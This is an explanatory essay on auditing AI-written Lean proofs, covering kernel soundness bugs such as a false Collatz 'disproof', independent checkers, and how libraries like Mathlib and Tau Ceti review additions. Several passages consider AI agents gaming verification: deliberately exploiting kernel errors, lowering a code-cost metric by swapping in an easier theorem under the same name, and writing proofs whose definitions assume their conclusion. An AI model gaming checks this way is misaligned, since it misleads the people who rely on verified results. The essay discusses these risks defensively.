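Henson replied that it did in practice. Whenever AI had been involved in a definition, Henson spent significant effort confirming that it matched the informal version. Henson added that this might be because most of the definitions came from computer science. A mathematical term often has one accepted meaning, while a paper about networks or programs may describe its model loosely and leave details to the reader. Srinivas gave another reason to expect checking to take a lot of effort. People can spot and repair bad definitions close to their own field, but they become less able to do so the further a definition is from it.

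Five months later, Buzzard had an example of an audit that took little effort. On 11 July 2026, a correspondent sent him a 12-page counterexample that OpenAI's model Sol had found to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes, a geometric generalization of groups. The counterexample is a group scheme of order 4 that does not obey this rule.

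Buzzard refused to read AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, the correspondent reported that Anthropic's model Fable had formalized everything, in a file of 1,076 lines. Buzzard first scanned the file to make sure that it contained only mathematics, since Lean code can also delete files. According to Xena, it then took under five minutes to confirm that:

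- the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, such as `HopfAlgebra`;
- the statement said that a counterexample exists;
- the proof compiled.

This was close to the best possible case. Buzzard is an expert in both the subject and Lean, and other people had already checked all the definitions. The form of the theorem also helped. It has no hypotheses and states that an object exists, so a proof has to produce the object, and contradictory hypotheses can't make the theorem true by accident.

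Less experienced users can also check statements if they know the mathematics. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about 10 hours of Lean classes were enough to check confidently that AI systems had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly. But Taylor already knew exactly what those theorems were supposed to say, so Chow's referee, who has to learn that from the paper, would need longer.

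Buzzard's own examples from November support Henson. The amount an auditor has to read depends very little on the length of the proof:

| Result | Size of the Lean code | What the statement needs beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to Grothendieck's question | 1,076 lines | nothing |
| Strong prime number theorem | about 25,000 lines | one definition |
| Classification of finite simple groups | statement's file imports over 250,000 lines | about 5,600 lines |
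| Hodge conjecture | statement only | over 10,000 lines |

Both of them are therefore right about some theorems. Checking a statement takes little work when it stays close to definitions that people have already reviewed, and a lot when it needs a new theory. AI systems make the second case more common, because they can now build a new theory in days and state theorems that Mathlib can't yet express. Buzzard had raised this possibility in February, when he asked what the downsides would be of letting AI speed up stating problems in the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory.

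How much people have to read also depends on whether anyone keeps the result of an audit. If one expert spends two weeks checking the definitions of the sporadic groups, and those definitions then enter a library that people trust, later readers can skip them, as Buzzard skipped `HopfAlgebra`. But if that library is Mathlib, the definitions first have to wait for its reviewers.

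## How far the proof checker can be trusted

An auditor who reads only statements and definitions relies on the kernel to reject every faulty proof. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a faulty "disproof" of a famous conjecture, as did a second checker written separately in another programming language. Over the next few weeks, researchers found more errors in the kernel, many with the help of AI systems.

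### Why a small kernel is enough

Most of a proof assistant consists of programs that help people write proofs. These programs are large and change often, so they are bound to contain mistakes. But the kernel checks whatever a tactic such as `omega` produces. As long as the kernel is correct and nothing else can certify a theorem, nobody has to trust `omega` or the AI system that chose to use it.

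Proof assistants can achieve this in different ways. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts two of them. Lean and Rocq follow the de Bruijn criterion. They build a complete proof object, which a separate program can check later. Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson originally developed, uses the LCF architecture, named after a proof assistant from the 1970s. In this design, "theorem" is a protected type in the programming language. A much simplified kernel might offer other programs only this:

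```sml
type formula
type thm
val assume       : formula -> thm
val modus_ponens : thm -> thm -> thm
```

`assume` takes a formula p and returns the theorem that p follows from p. `modus_ponens` takes the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and returns "q". A tactic can call these functions in any order, but it has no other way to make a `thm`. The system can therefore discard each step once it has the resulting theorem. Discarding steps saves memory, but leaves no stored proof for a second program to check.

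### What an auditor still has to trust

Even a perfectly programmed kernel would be useless if its logic allowed a contradiction. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with the assumption that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large for standard set theory to prove that they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) go further in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. They show that Lean can prove a claim about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, exactly when set theory with this assumption can. Set theorists have studied inaccessible cardinals for about a century without finding a contradiction, so the logic is probably not the weakest point.

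These results cover Lean's three usual axioms, but a proof may add others. Some Lean proofs do long calculations by running compiled code. The axiom audit then lists an extra assumption, because the proof also relies on the compiler being correct. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem mentioned in the first section exploited a fault in a function that cuts up strings, not in the kernel. Trail of Bits found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

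The kernel also depends on the software it runs on. *log who watches the watchers* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes using a Claude agent to look for faults in lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof of correctness. After 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code but one in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for compiled Lean programs. That error affected every version of Lean.

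In August, Lean's developers fixed another memory fault in the runtime. According to *Lean 4.33.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), the fault could have led the official kernel to accept a false theorem on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The same release required a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases.

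Hardware can fail too, but repeating the check on another computer guards against most accidental faults. The program that displays statements poses a different risk. If it prints a formula misleadingly, the auditor can misunderstand what was proved even when the kernel checked the proof correctly.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

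On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on 28 July to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should never have a proof. Lean's developers proposed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

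The kernel had left out a check on certain complicated type definitions, which could let it accept a false theorem. This kind of mistake is called a soundness error, and here it was in the program rather than in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because the part of Lean that translates source code for the kernel made the missing check itself. Exploiting the error required metaprogramming, in this case code that sends definitions directly to the kernel.

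The disproof also passed nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have the same error, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated error, which Bailey's project had since fixed. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator, which compares a finished proof with a reference statement, did not by itself prevent an author from exploiting the error, because it relied on the same kernel.

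The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports another error that month, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. Earlier in the year, researchers had used AI to find seven errors in Rocq's kernel.

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more errors in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed what it found, made the kernel check more of its own assumptions, and added the Collatz exploit to a public collection of tests for checkers. They also changed Comparator's public website to run nanoda by default and began following nanoda's updates daily. The Lean release of 10 August lists twelve kernel changes. Five fixed definite soundness errors, two of which could have misled someone using Comparator without an independent checker.

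### Why two checkers can fail together

If two checkers made mistakes independently, a faulty proof would rarely get past both. An accidental mistake in a proof would have to hit an error in each checker at the same step. But someone trying to get a false proof accepted only needs each checker to have a soundness error somewhere, because a single proof can exploit two unrelated errors, as the Collatz disproof shows. If each checker independently has a one in ten chance of containing such an error, the chance that both do is one in a hundred.

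Checkers can also share errors. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same error as the official kernel in the Collatz case because Carneiro had copied that part of the kernel's design. Programmers working separately may misunderstand a rule in the same way. In August, Selsam's work exposed a mistake in how the official kernel recognises propositions, and nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. Lean's developers believed that lean4lean was unaffected this time.

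| Error in the official kernel or runtime | Date of fix | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on type definitions (Collatz) | 28 July | older version accepted the proof because of another error |
| Mistakes found by OpenAI's cybersecurity system | by 10 August | caught all of them |
| Reuse of earlier comparisons | 21 August | rejected both false proofs |
| Recognising propositions | 21 August | accepted the false proof |
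| Memory corruption in the runtime | 21 August | unaffected |

The table supports using several checkers, as long as they are up to date and differ from one another. Nanoda alone would have missed the error about propositions, and lean4lean alone would have missed the one behind the Collatz disproof. Current versions of both would probably have stopped both proofs.

By late November, nanoda had rejected all 97 public test cases that a checker must reject and accepted 148 of the 150 that it must accept, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. However, the site counts a crash as a rejection. Many of the tests also target known kinds of error, so a perfect score is little evidence that a checker would catch errors nobody has thought of.

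### What belongs in the kernel

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that independent checking still works, because the disproof needed two distinct errors in two programs. He also rejected a suggestion to restrict metaprogramming, since a hostile author could bypass that part of Lean anyway. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input by itself. Because proofs are stored, any number of separate programs can also check them.

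In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, dated 30 July, Paulson (2026) argues that stored proofs take up memory for little benefit. Paulson did not know of any case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compares keeping proof objects to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that the independent checker nanoda had caught every mistake found by OpenAI's cybersecurity system. This weakens Paulson's objection, but researchers had gone looking for those errors, so it is not evidence that a second checker has ever removed a false theorem from a working library.

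Paulson's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types. These types define objects by listing the ways to construct them. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Isabelle instead derives such types, and functions that call themselves, from a few basic principles. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in a derivation can't make the system accept a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. The Collatz error was in Lean's rules for inductive types, and Paulson says that several of Rocq's past errors also came from features built into its kernel.

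A smaller kernel does not guarantee soundness, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness errors too. An alternative is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that an effort to verify lean4lean had already exposed one soundness error in Lean. But in August 2026 the project's consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, which Paulson would rather derive than build into the kernel, so it had not exposed the Collatz error.

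Another verified checker arrived in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if that set theory is consistent. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

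The official Lean kernel checked this consistency proof, so a false proof could have passed only because of an error in that kernel. Other checkers can examine the same proof. People also have to read the consistency theorem to confirm that it means what they think it does.

A fault in the compiler or runtime could still make con-leche run incorrectly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, so a fault that affects one program is unlikely to affect the other. But they share a design, so both depend on the same consistency proof. De Moura also reports work on simpler kernels, which would address part of Paulson's criticism.

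### The new recheck commands

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit the system. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever their author intended. The blue check marks that Lean's editor shows beside proved theorems are enough for everyday honest work, but the manual recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious. By this standard, a successful build is not enough to validate an AI-written library that nobody has reviewed.

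The Lean FRO wants rechecking to become routine. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, it planned new commands for Lake, Lean's build tool. `lake check` would recheck a project with the official kernel, adding a word to the command would select another checker, and `lake check --paranoid` would run every checker supplied with Lean. The FRO also promised to include Comparator with Lean, and to let `lake build` skip the kernel so that users would see building and checking as separate steps.

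By 15 October, Lean 4.35.0 had brought two of these commands:

```text
lake check
lake check --paranoid
```

The plain command exports the finished proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox with a version of the official kernel without most of the surrounding software. The `--paranoid` option adds nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, along with a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. De Moura's announcement does not include the build mode without kernel checks or say that Comparator now comes with Lean. It lists support for any checker a user prefers as future work.

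Rechecking is hardest for the largest AI-written developments. De Moura says the current method for external checkers does not scale to projects such as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof or a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem with more than 50 million lines. Nanoda took 16 minutes and 5.9 GB of memory to check Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines. If time and memory grew in proportion to length, 50 million lines would take more than five hours and nearly 120 GB. The time is manageable, but few mathematicians have a computer with that much memory. The Lean FRO is working on more compact export files and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

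### Would anyone notice an obscure false lemma?

Human understanding probably helped expose the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, even if nobody followed the argument. The conjecture has been open for nearly a century and extensive computer searches have found no counterexample, so anyone who knew this had good reason to suspect the checker. They could also ask which number supposedly never reaches 1. Once Gopinathan had a short proof of `False`, people could see that the kernel was wrong without knowing anything about the conjecture.

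A false lemma deep inside an AI-written library might go unnoticed. Suppose it gives an upper bound of 3n for a quantity that can reach 4n. Few people would have an expectation of what the constant should be, and the lemma's name and comment could accurately describe the false statement. Later proofs could use the lemma for months before someone derived an obviously false result from it.

An agent is unlikely to exploit a kernel error by accident, since the errors that Lean's developers described in July could be exploited only through metaprogramming. Ordinary mathematical mistakes are much more common, and the kernel is very good at catching them. Xena reports that a sign error led to the retraction of three of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October, none of which came with Lean code. But it also quotes sceptics who point out that AI systems may exploit whatever gets a proof accepted.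 An agent told to finish a proof by any means could deliberately look for a kernel error.

People can find such errors without a surprising theorem to reveal them. Hulin and Selsam found theirs by searching the kernel for faults, and an attempt to prove a checker correct in Carneiro's project revealed another. After each fix, maintainers can recheck the whole library. If a lemma's proof depended on the error, the corrected kernel will reject that proof, whether or not anyone understands the lemma. This works only for errors that somebody has found, and only if the library is small enough to recheck.

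## Who approves an addition: people, AI reviewers or no one

The kernel checks only that a proof is valid, so it accepts true theorems that nobody needs and theorems whose names overstate what they prove. A library therefore needs rules for what to add, and usually someone to apply them. In Mathlib, people approve every change. Once AI systems could write Lean faster than people could read it, even some of Mathlib's maintainers began to ask how much that approval mattered.

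### Buzzard's question

On 4 February 2026, when Buzzard imagined a copy of Mathlib that AI systems extend and maintain, he wanted other Lean users to tell him what exactly would go wrong. He needed a great deal of theory about elliptic curves for his own work on Fermat's Last Theorem, progress was slow, and he thought AI tools could probably produce it. He expected the result to have these defects:

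- proofs ten times as long as an expert's;
- unnecessary definitions, without the supporting lemmas that make a definition usable;
- lemmas that should have been steps inside another proof;
- proofs that would be hard to maintain.

But it might also contain a complete proof of the main theorem. He asked about the library as a whole, "How does it collapse, if it collapses at all?", and told people to assume the money would not run out.

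Buzzard's argument for such a library was that Mathlib does two jobs. It holds clean theorems built on the right abstractions, and it is a base from which AI systems can prove new results. The second job may not need good proofs. Buzzard guessed that about 1,000 more definitions would be enough to state the big new theorems in every area of mathematics. He thought people would need several years to write them, but AI systems might need only months.

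The most damaging objection concerned those definitions. Michael Rothgang, who works on differential geometry in Lean, replied that finding the right definition was the hardest part of the work. As a test case, Buzzard chose the connected reductive group, a basic object in the Langlands program. Anyone defining it must first decide whether to treat it as a geometric object (a scheme) or an algebraic one (a Hopf algebra). The mathematician Brian Conrad warned Buzzard that one tempting definition of "reductive" fails over some fields, and recommended another that rules out certain unipotent subgroups. Conrad then listed several equivalent definitions of "unipotent".

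When Buzzard asked a cheap version of Claude to define a reductive group, it left out the unipotent condition. A library that accepted this definition as `ReductiveGroup` would have repeated the mistake of `IsEven`, which holds for every number, on a subject where few readers would notice. Buzzard concluded that AI was not ready for such definitions. Models have improved a great deal since then, and reductive groups are now on Tau Ceti's list of subjects for AI systems to formalize. But experts don't get definitions right immediately either. Buzzard recalled that his own group had needed three attempts each to define schemes and group cohomology.

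Bad definitions could also spread. Alex Meiburg, another participant in Buzzard's discussion, imagined an AI system adding a `greatestTwinPrime` that made no mathematical sense, and other systems building on it. Models tend to imitate the code they are shown, so each poor definition would make the next one more likely. Shreyas Srinivas had a similar worry about training, because a carelessly built library could soon give new models far more text to learn from than Mathlib does.

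Alex Kontorovich passed on a reply to this from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who argues that mathematics corrects itself. He says an AI system that gets the definition of a group wrong will run into trouble when it uses the definition, and will go back and fix it, as people do. This is plausible for a definition that is too narrow, because theorems that should apply won't. A definition that is too broad causes trouble only when somebody needs a consequence that fails, for example that every "even" number is twice a natural number. Even then, an agent may add the missing fact as a hypothesis instead of fixing the definition.

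Chris Birkbeck feared that nobody would bother to write a good version of a theory once a bad one existed, because the author would get little credit for it. Filippo Nuccio thought the greatest risk was losing the shared skill of designing a formal library, which Mathlib's contributors have learned by struggling to meet its standards. He doubted that a community could recover this skill once people stopped passing it on. Jireh Loreaux argued that such a library would serve only one purpose of formalization, checking that results are true, and would not help with teaching, explaining or finding better abstractions.

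Terence Tao pointed out that something like Buzzard's library already existed in the Equational Theories Project, which settled 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. For example, if x ∘ y = x for all x and y, then ∘ must be associative, because (x ∘ y) ∘ z and x ∘ (y ∘ z) both reduce to x. Older kinds of automation produced almost all the proofs, few of which give any insight. The project formalized about 600,000 of the results in Lean, and the rest follow by chaining these together.

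An auditor can manage these 22 million results because they all have the same form. Anyone who understands what a law is, and what it means for one law to imply another, can read any statement in the collection. A library about elliptic curves lacks this uniformity because each new layer has its own definitions.

### Mathlib: people approve every change

Anyone may review a proposed change to Mathlib. Suppose a contributor submits `even_add_even`, the duplicate of `Even.add` from the first section. It compiles and passes the automatic checks, so it joins a public queue. A reader notices the duplicate and adds the label "awaiting-author", and the contributor must respond before the process starts again. If the lemma were new and useful, a member of the reviewer team would mark it as ready, and a maintainer would make the final decision to approve it. A program called bors would then merge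 the change.

Mathlib's contributor guide also describes a faster review process for pull requests labelled "easy". A change generally doesn't qualify if it is longer than 25 lines, alters an existing definition or theorem statement, or adds a definition or file. New definitions, whose meaning Lean can't check, therefore usually go through the slower process.

In an October 2025 talk, Rothgang, one of Baanen's co-authors, said there were 53 reviewers, 26 of them maintainers. The guide put the number of open pull requests in September 2025 at just under 2,000, or about 77 for each maintainer. The blogger thequantummilkman says the backlog is growing, partly because of AI coding tools, but found no statistics to confirm this. Rothgang said in February 2026 that getting code reviewed had become less of a bottleneck than tidying it for submission.

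At Mathlib's recent rate of about 400,000 lines a year, its reviewers would need about 16 years to approve the 6.5 million lines now in Tau Ceti.

### Disclosing AI use and vouching for the code

Mathlib's AI policy grew out of a suggestion by Rothgang (2025), in *policy proposal*, that authors state in the pull request whether they used AI. The reason was that people and AI systems make different mistakes, so a reviewer who knows how an author produced the code knows what to look for. Thomas Murrills gave the example of a comment that an AI tool had completed with words that read well but changed its meaning.

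Some contributors disagreed. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa thought reviewers should judge only the quality of the code, as they would if a friend had helped the author. Niels Voss warned that if reviewers held disclosed AI use against a submission, authors would have a reason to lie. This remains a weakness of the rule, because no program can reliably tell whether an author has followed it.

The policy Mathlib adopted requires authors to explain which tools they used and how, to be able to vouch for all the code they submit, and to understand everything an AI system wrote. Authors who don't meet these requirements may, in the guide's words, be "expecting others to do the real work". Reviewers can partly test an author's understanding by asking why a definition takes the form it does, but the author can pass the question to a chatbot. Snir Broshi complained in the 2025 discussion that reviewing sometimes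 felt like chatting with a language model without knowing it.

The guide also states that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of Mathlib's standards "by a large margin", and it still did so in June. Ilin and Nugent's expert review found only one of 62 AI-written definitions properly done, which supports this judgement for the models of that spring. The review is much weaker evidence about the models of December, which have since written far larger developments. But those developments mainly show that AI systems can now prove hard theorems, whereas Mathlib's standards also cover generality, fit with the rest of the library and ease of maintenance.

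AI can also help review additions. In *botbaki*, Morrison (2026) invited Mathlib's reviewers to try an AI reviewer of that name. On the first pull request, it found two real mistakes, a misnamed lemma and a redundant command. It also made two bad suggestions, one of which was to replace a final `simp` with `simp only`, contrary to Mathlib's own advice. Sébastien Gouëzel, who had submitted the pull request, called the result "quite nice". One trial isn't enough to judge the tool's accuracy, but a wrong suggestion does little harm when a person decides whether to follow it.

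### merely-true: automatic merging

In late 2025, Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin had already planned a library much like Buzzard's. They called it "merely-true" because a contribution only had to be true. thequantummilkman quotes its rules in full. A contributor needs an account that belongs to an identifiable person, laboratory or company. Any pull request from such an account merges automatically, without review, if it compiles without errors, `sorry` or new axioms.

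Contributors may also change or delete one another's work, and the only protection against abuse is that everyone knows who the contributors are. This matters more to an auditor than the lack of review. If one company's agent edits a definition that another company's theorem uses, no person has to approve the edit, and the theorem may still compile but mean something different. An auditor could rely only on a fixed version of the library and would have to read every definition that wasn't from Mathlib.

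When Mathlib moves to a new version of Lean, merely-true would save a copy of the old library, then delete every file that no longer compiles. In Buzzard's discussion, Floris van Doorn called this the "most genius rule" of the proposal. The rule would show which AI-written proofs are robust, and the deleted files would make a good test for repair tools. But most of Lean Pool's upgrades broke at least half of its projects, so thequantummilkman was right to worry that large parts of the library would regularly be deleted.

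thequantummilkman also suggested a way to settle disputes about edits without human judges. A program would merge a change only if it lowered the library's total cost, which might look like this:

log(T) + log(V) + log(Σ pᵢ²) + log(C)

T is the number of tokens (the small pieces Lean divides code into), V the number of linter violations, pᵢ the length of the i-th proof in tokens, and C the number of processor cycles needed to compile everything. Squaring the lengths penalises long proofs. One proof of 100 tokens adds 10,000 to the sum, while ten proofs of 10 tokens add 1,000 in total.

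The formula fails if a library has no linter violations, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no later change could lower the cost. Using log(1 + V) would fix that. A harder problem is that every term measures the form of the code, so an agent could lower the cost by replacing a difficult theorem with an easier one under the same name.

On the day Buzzard asked his question, Morrison said that merely-true had never been launched and proposed that people use it for the experiment. By August, Ilin's Lean Pool described itself as between Mathlib and merely-true. Lean Pool and Tau Ceti now take in large amounts of AI-written work, but neither merges it automatically without review.

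### Lean Pool: linters and a language model

Lean Pool accepts complete formalizations of named results, from people or AI systems, if their licence allows it. AI agents search every day for finished projects and prepare them for the archive, so many arrive without their authors doing anything. According to Ilin, a submission must first pass automatic checks, which also limit file and proof size and stop authors from raising Lean's resource limits. A language model then reviews it, and the maintainers oversee the merge.

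The model's review covers what the automatic checks can't, including whether the formal statement matches the claim on the project's card, whether the result is significant and whether the sources are right. Its reports have identified mismatched statements, incomplete results, missing attribution and duplicate definitions. Ilin kept 296 of these reports, and in most of them the model approved the submission. Its verdict isn't final. Of the pull requests whose last recorded review requested changes, the maintainers closed some and merged others.

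Nobody has checked how often the reviews were right. Ilin did count how often two reviews of the same pull request reached the same verdict, which they did in 37 of 69 pairs (54 per cent). But the two reviews in each pair looked at different versions, and the verdict ought to change if the author had fixed the code in between. The figure therefore can't show whether the reviewer is consistent, and a consistent reviewer could still be wrong.

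The cost of a review rose sharply when the service changed:

| Service | Reports with a price | Total | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 285 | $308.52 | $1.08 | $0.20 |
| Newer | 6 | $752.38 | $125.40 | $89.03 |

The older service read only a limited amount of each submission. The newer one divides a large project into portions, reviews each, and then combines the findings, returning to the code where questions remain. It ran on a subscription, so its prices are also estimates of what the work would have cost at standard rates. Six reports are too few for a firm figure, but at their mean price, reviewing each of the archive's 211 projects once would have cost about $26,000, a modest sum for 3.2 million lines if the reviews are good.

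The maintainers had switched the service off by 21 September 2026, and its last recorded report is from 13 September. Lean Pool has since grown to 406 projects. Unless they have restarted the service, nearly half of the archive was added without this review, though an AI agent inspects open submissions in a separate daily job.

### Tau Ceti: human plans, AI authors and AI reviewers

In Tau Ceti, by contrast, people write and review the roadmaps, which set out what to formalize and in what order, and AI systems write all the Lean code. People also write the rubrics that AI reviewers follow. People can report mistakes in the code, but an AI system corrects them.

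Tau Ceti has separate rubrics for scope, correctness, reuse, attribution, API design (how convenient a definition is for other authors), generality, placement, naming, documentation, proof quality and deprecation. For each, the reviewer can approve the change, request improvements or block it. The rubrics are adversarial, meaning they instruct the reviewer to look for faults, including misformalizations, statements that are true only because they never apply, and "pushing around the lump in the carpet".

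The last phrase describes a proof that moves its difficulty somewhere else. Take the theorem that every increasing sequence of real numbers with an upper bound has a limit:

```lean
open Filter Topology

structure BoundedIncreasingSeq where
  a : ℕ → ℝ
  mono : Monotone a
  bdd : ∃ C, ∀ n, a n ≤ C
  lim : ∃ l, Tendsto a atTop (𝓝 l)

theorem BoundedIncreasingSeq.exists_limit (s : BoundedIncreasingSeq) :
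    ∃ l, Tendsto s.a atTop (𝓝 l) := s.lim
```

The proof is one word long because the definition's `lim` field already requires the sequence to have a limit. Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a particular sequence must first prove that it converges. Lean accepts the code, the axiom audit shows no problems, and the name fits the statement.

A reviewer who worked through the rubrics would have several chances to catch this. The correctness rubric should lead it to notice that the definition assumes the conclusion, the reuse rubric to find that Mathlib already has the real theorem, `tendsto_atTop_ciSup`, and the generality rubric to question the restriction to real numbers. Separate rubrics are useful because a reviewer that overlooks the extra field may still find the duplicate. For a theorem new to both libraries, only the correctness rubric would be likely to help.

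Other rules keep each change small enough to review. A pull request may add at most 3,000 lines and remove at most 2,000, and a new file may have at most 1,250. Tau Ceti also bans stacked pull requests, in which one unmerged change builds on another. If an agent could submit ten changes in a stack, a reviewer of the tenth would have to assume the first nine were sound, and a fault in the first could undo all the others. A program detects stacks and closes them.

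The project built a system that automatically starts a review of each pull request, but the system was off in early December 2026. Contributors instead run reviews from their own computers with Claude or OpenAI's Codex, in an environment that keeps their personal settings from affecting the result. The reviewer may therefore be the same model that wrote the code.

An author can also respond to a rejection and ask for another review. This is reasonable, since reviewers make mistakes, but it gives a faulty change more chances to pass, and an agent can keep trying without getting tired. If each review independently had a 10 per cent chance of missing a particular fault, at least one of five reviews would miss it 41 per cent of the time.

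There is little evidence on how well the reviews work. Tau Ceti keeps a public archive of them for evaluation and has prototypes in which human and AI judges compare two reviews of the same change, but it has not published an error rate. The lack of evidence is a pressing problem because the library is growing quickly. It grew from 1.46 million lines on 21 September to 6.5 million later in the year, which took at least about 1,700 pull requests, since each adds at most 3,000 lines.

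Tau Ceti's documentation describes AI-written definitions as untrustworthy until something establishes trust in them. The project expects most of that trust to come from later use, as people prove more theorems about a definition and connect it to other subjects. It is also working on tools for auditing long definition chains quickly. Anyone who can comment on a pull request, including an outside expert who spots a bad definition before it is merged, can add the label "hold", which pauses the review and keeps the pull request out of the library.

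### What a person can still audit

The four arrangements leave different things for a person to check:

| | Mathlib | merely-true (proposed) | Lean Pool | Tau Ceti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may add | anyone who can vouch for the code | approved, identifiable accounts | people and AI agents with a complete, licensed project | AI agents that contributors run |
| Who reviews | volunteers, then a maintainer | nobody | a language model (when switched on) and maintainers | AI reviewers, under rubrics written by people |
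| What blocks a merge | a failed check or a maintainer's objection | a failed check | a failed check or a maintainer's decision | a failed check or a critical review |
| What people are expected to have read | the whole change | nothing | not specified | the roadmap |

Someone who wants to rely on a theorem in Mathlib can usually trust its definitions, because at least one other person has read them and the review is public. In Lean Pool, they have to check each project's definitions separately. Tau Ceti is integrated like Mathlib, so one careful reading of a definition could cover many theorems, but the reader has to check a specific version, because agents may change the definition the next day.

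A roadmap helps with this kind of audit if it is specific. If it contains Conrad's definition, the auditor can compare the result with a text that a person wrote before the code, whereas if it lists only "the theory of reductive groups", the agent makes every decision. Tau Ceti's roadmaps are mostly prose with a little Lean, so the comparison still requires someone who can read both.

None of the four has a standard way to record that a person has checked a definition after it entered the library. A mark with the reader's name would be enough if it lapsed automatically whenever the definition, or anything in its definition chain, changed. Experts could then add to one another's audits without reading whole pull requests.

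### High standards for statements, lower ones for proofs

Geoffrey Irving has proposed a different compromise, keeping high standards for definitions and statements but not for all proofs. Because of proof irrelevance, somebody can replace a poor proof later without affecting anything that uses the theorem. A poor definition is much harder to replace because other statements depend on it.

Skipping proofs would also save reviewers time. If definitions and statements make up 30 per cent of Mathlib's text, as they do in the Archive of Formal Proofs, and every line takes equally long to read, reviewers who skipped proofs could handle three times as much material. The actual gain would be smaller because definitions take more thought than proofs. Even at three times its present rate, Mathlib would grow by only 1.2 million lines a year, less than a fifth of what AI systems have written for Tau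 Ceti since July.

Some of Mathlib's maintainers had already given reasons for caution. When Paris offered the community his AI-written repository in February 2026, David Loeffler found that many of its results duplicated Mathlib's, and said that Mathlib's reviewers were overworked. Commelin, speaking personally, wrote that AI systems produce code that looks useful and polished whether or not it is. He wanted Mathlib to consider such code only after it had proved its value in separate projects. This policy is stricter than Irving's because it applies to proofs as well as definitions.

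Reading proofs also improves the statements in a library. During the February discussion, Buzzard looked at a lemma comparing two polynomials of different degree, which the AI system Aristotle had proved in 30 lines. He objected, as a maintainer, that the argument had little to do with polynomials. The lemma should follow from the general fact that a function can exceed a faster-growing one only on a bounded set. A reviewer who read only the statement would have had no reason to object, and Mathlib would have gained the fact about polynomials without the more useful general one.

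## Can formal checking replace understanding?

The polynomial proof that Buzzard objected to was correct, and Lean had accepted it. His objection matters only if people need more from a proof than the knowledge that it is valid. Someone who thinks they don't might argue like this:

1. The kernel accepts only valid proofs.
2. The formal statement means what people take it to mean.
3. Nothing else that a user or maintainer needs depends on a person understanding the proof.
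4. So no person needs to understand the proof.

If several up-to-date checkers have accepted a proof, and an expert has read its statement and every definition the statement depends on, the risk of a kernel bug or a wrong statement is about as low as anyone can make it. Whether formal checking can replace understanding then depends on whether people need anything else from the proof.

### Proofs, statements and whole libraries

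The conclusion applies only to proofs. The argument doesn't show that people can stop understanding statements, because it assumes that someone has compared the formal statement with the intended claim. A reader can ignore all 600 cases in the proof that 6 divides n(n + 1)(n + 2), but still has to know what "divides" means.

In *Discussion*, Buzzard (2025) opened a debate among Lean users about AI-written proofs, and one participant, Eric Vergo, gave an extreme example. Vergo, a former engineer, spent about 100 hours prompting Claude Code to write more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials and roots of unity. All the code compiled, and the proof may well have been valid, but Vergo did not understand some of the statements and had little confidence that they expressed the intended relationship.

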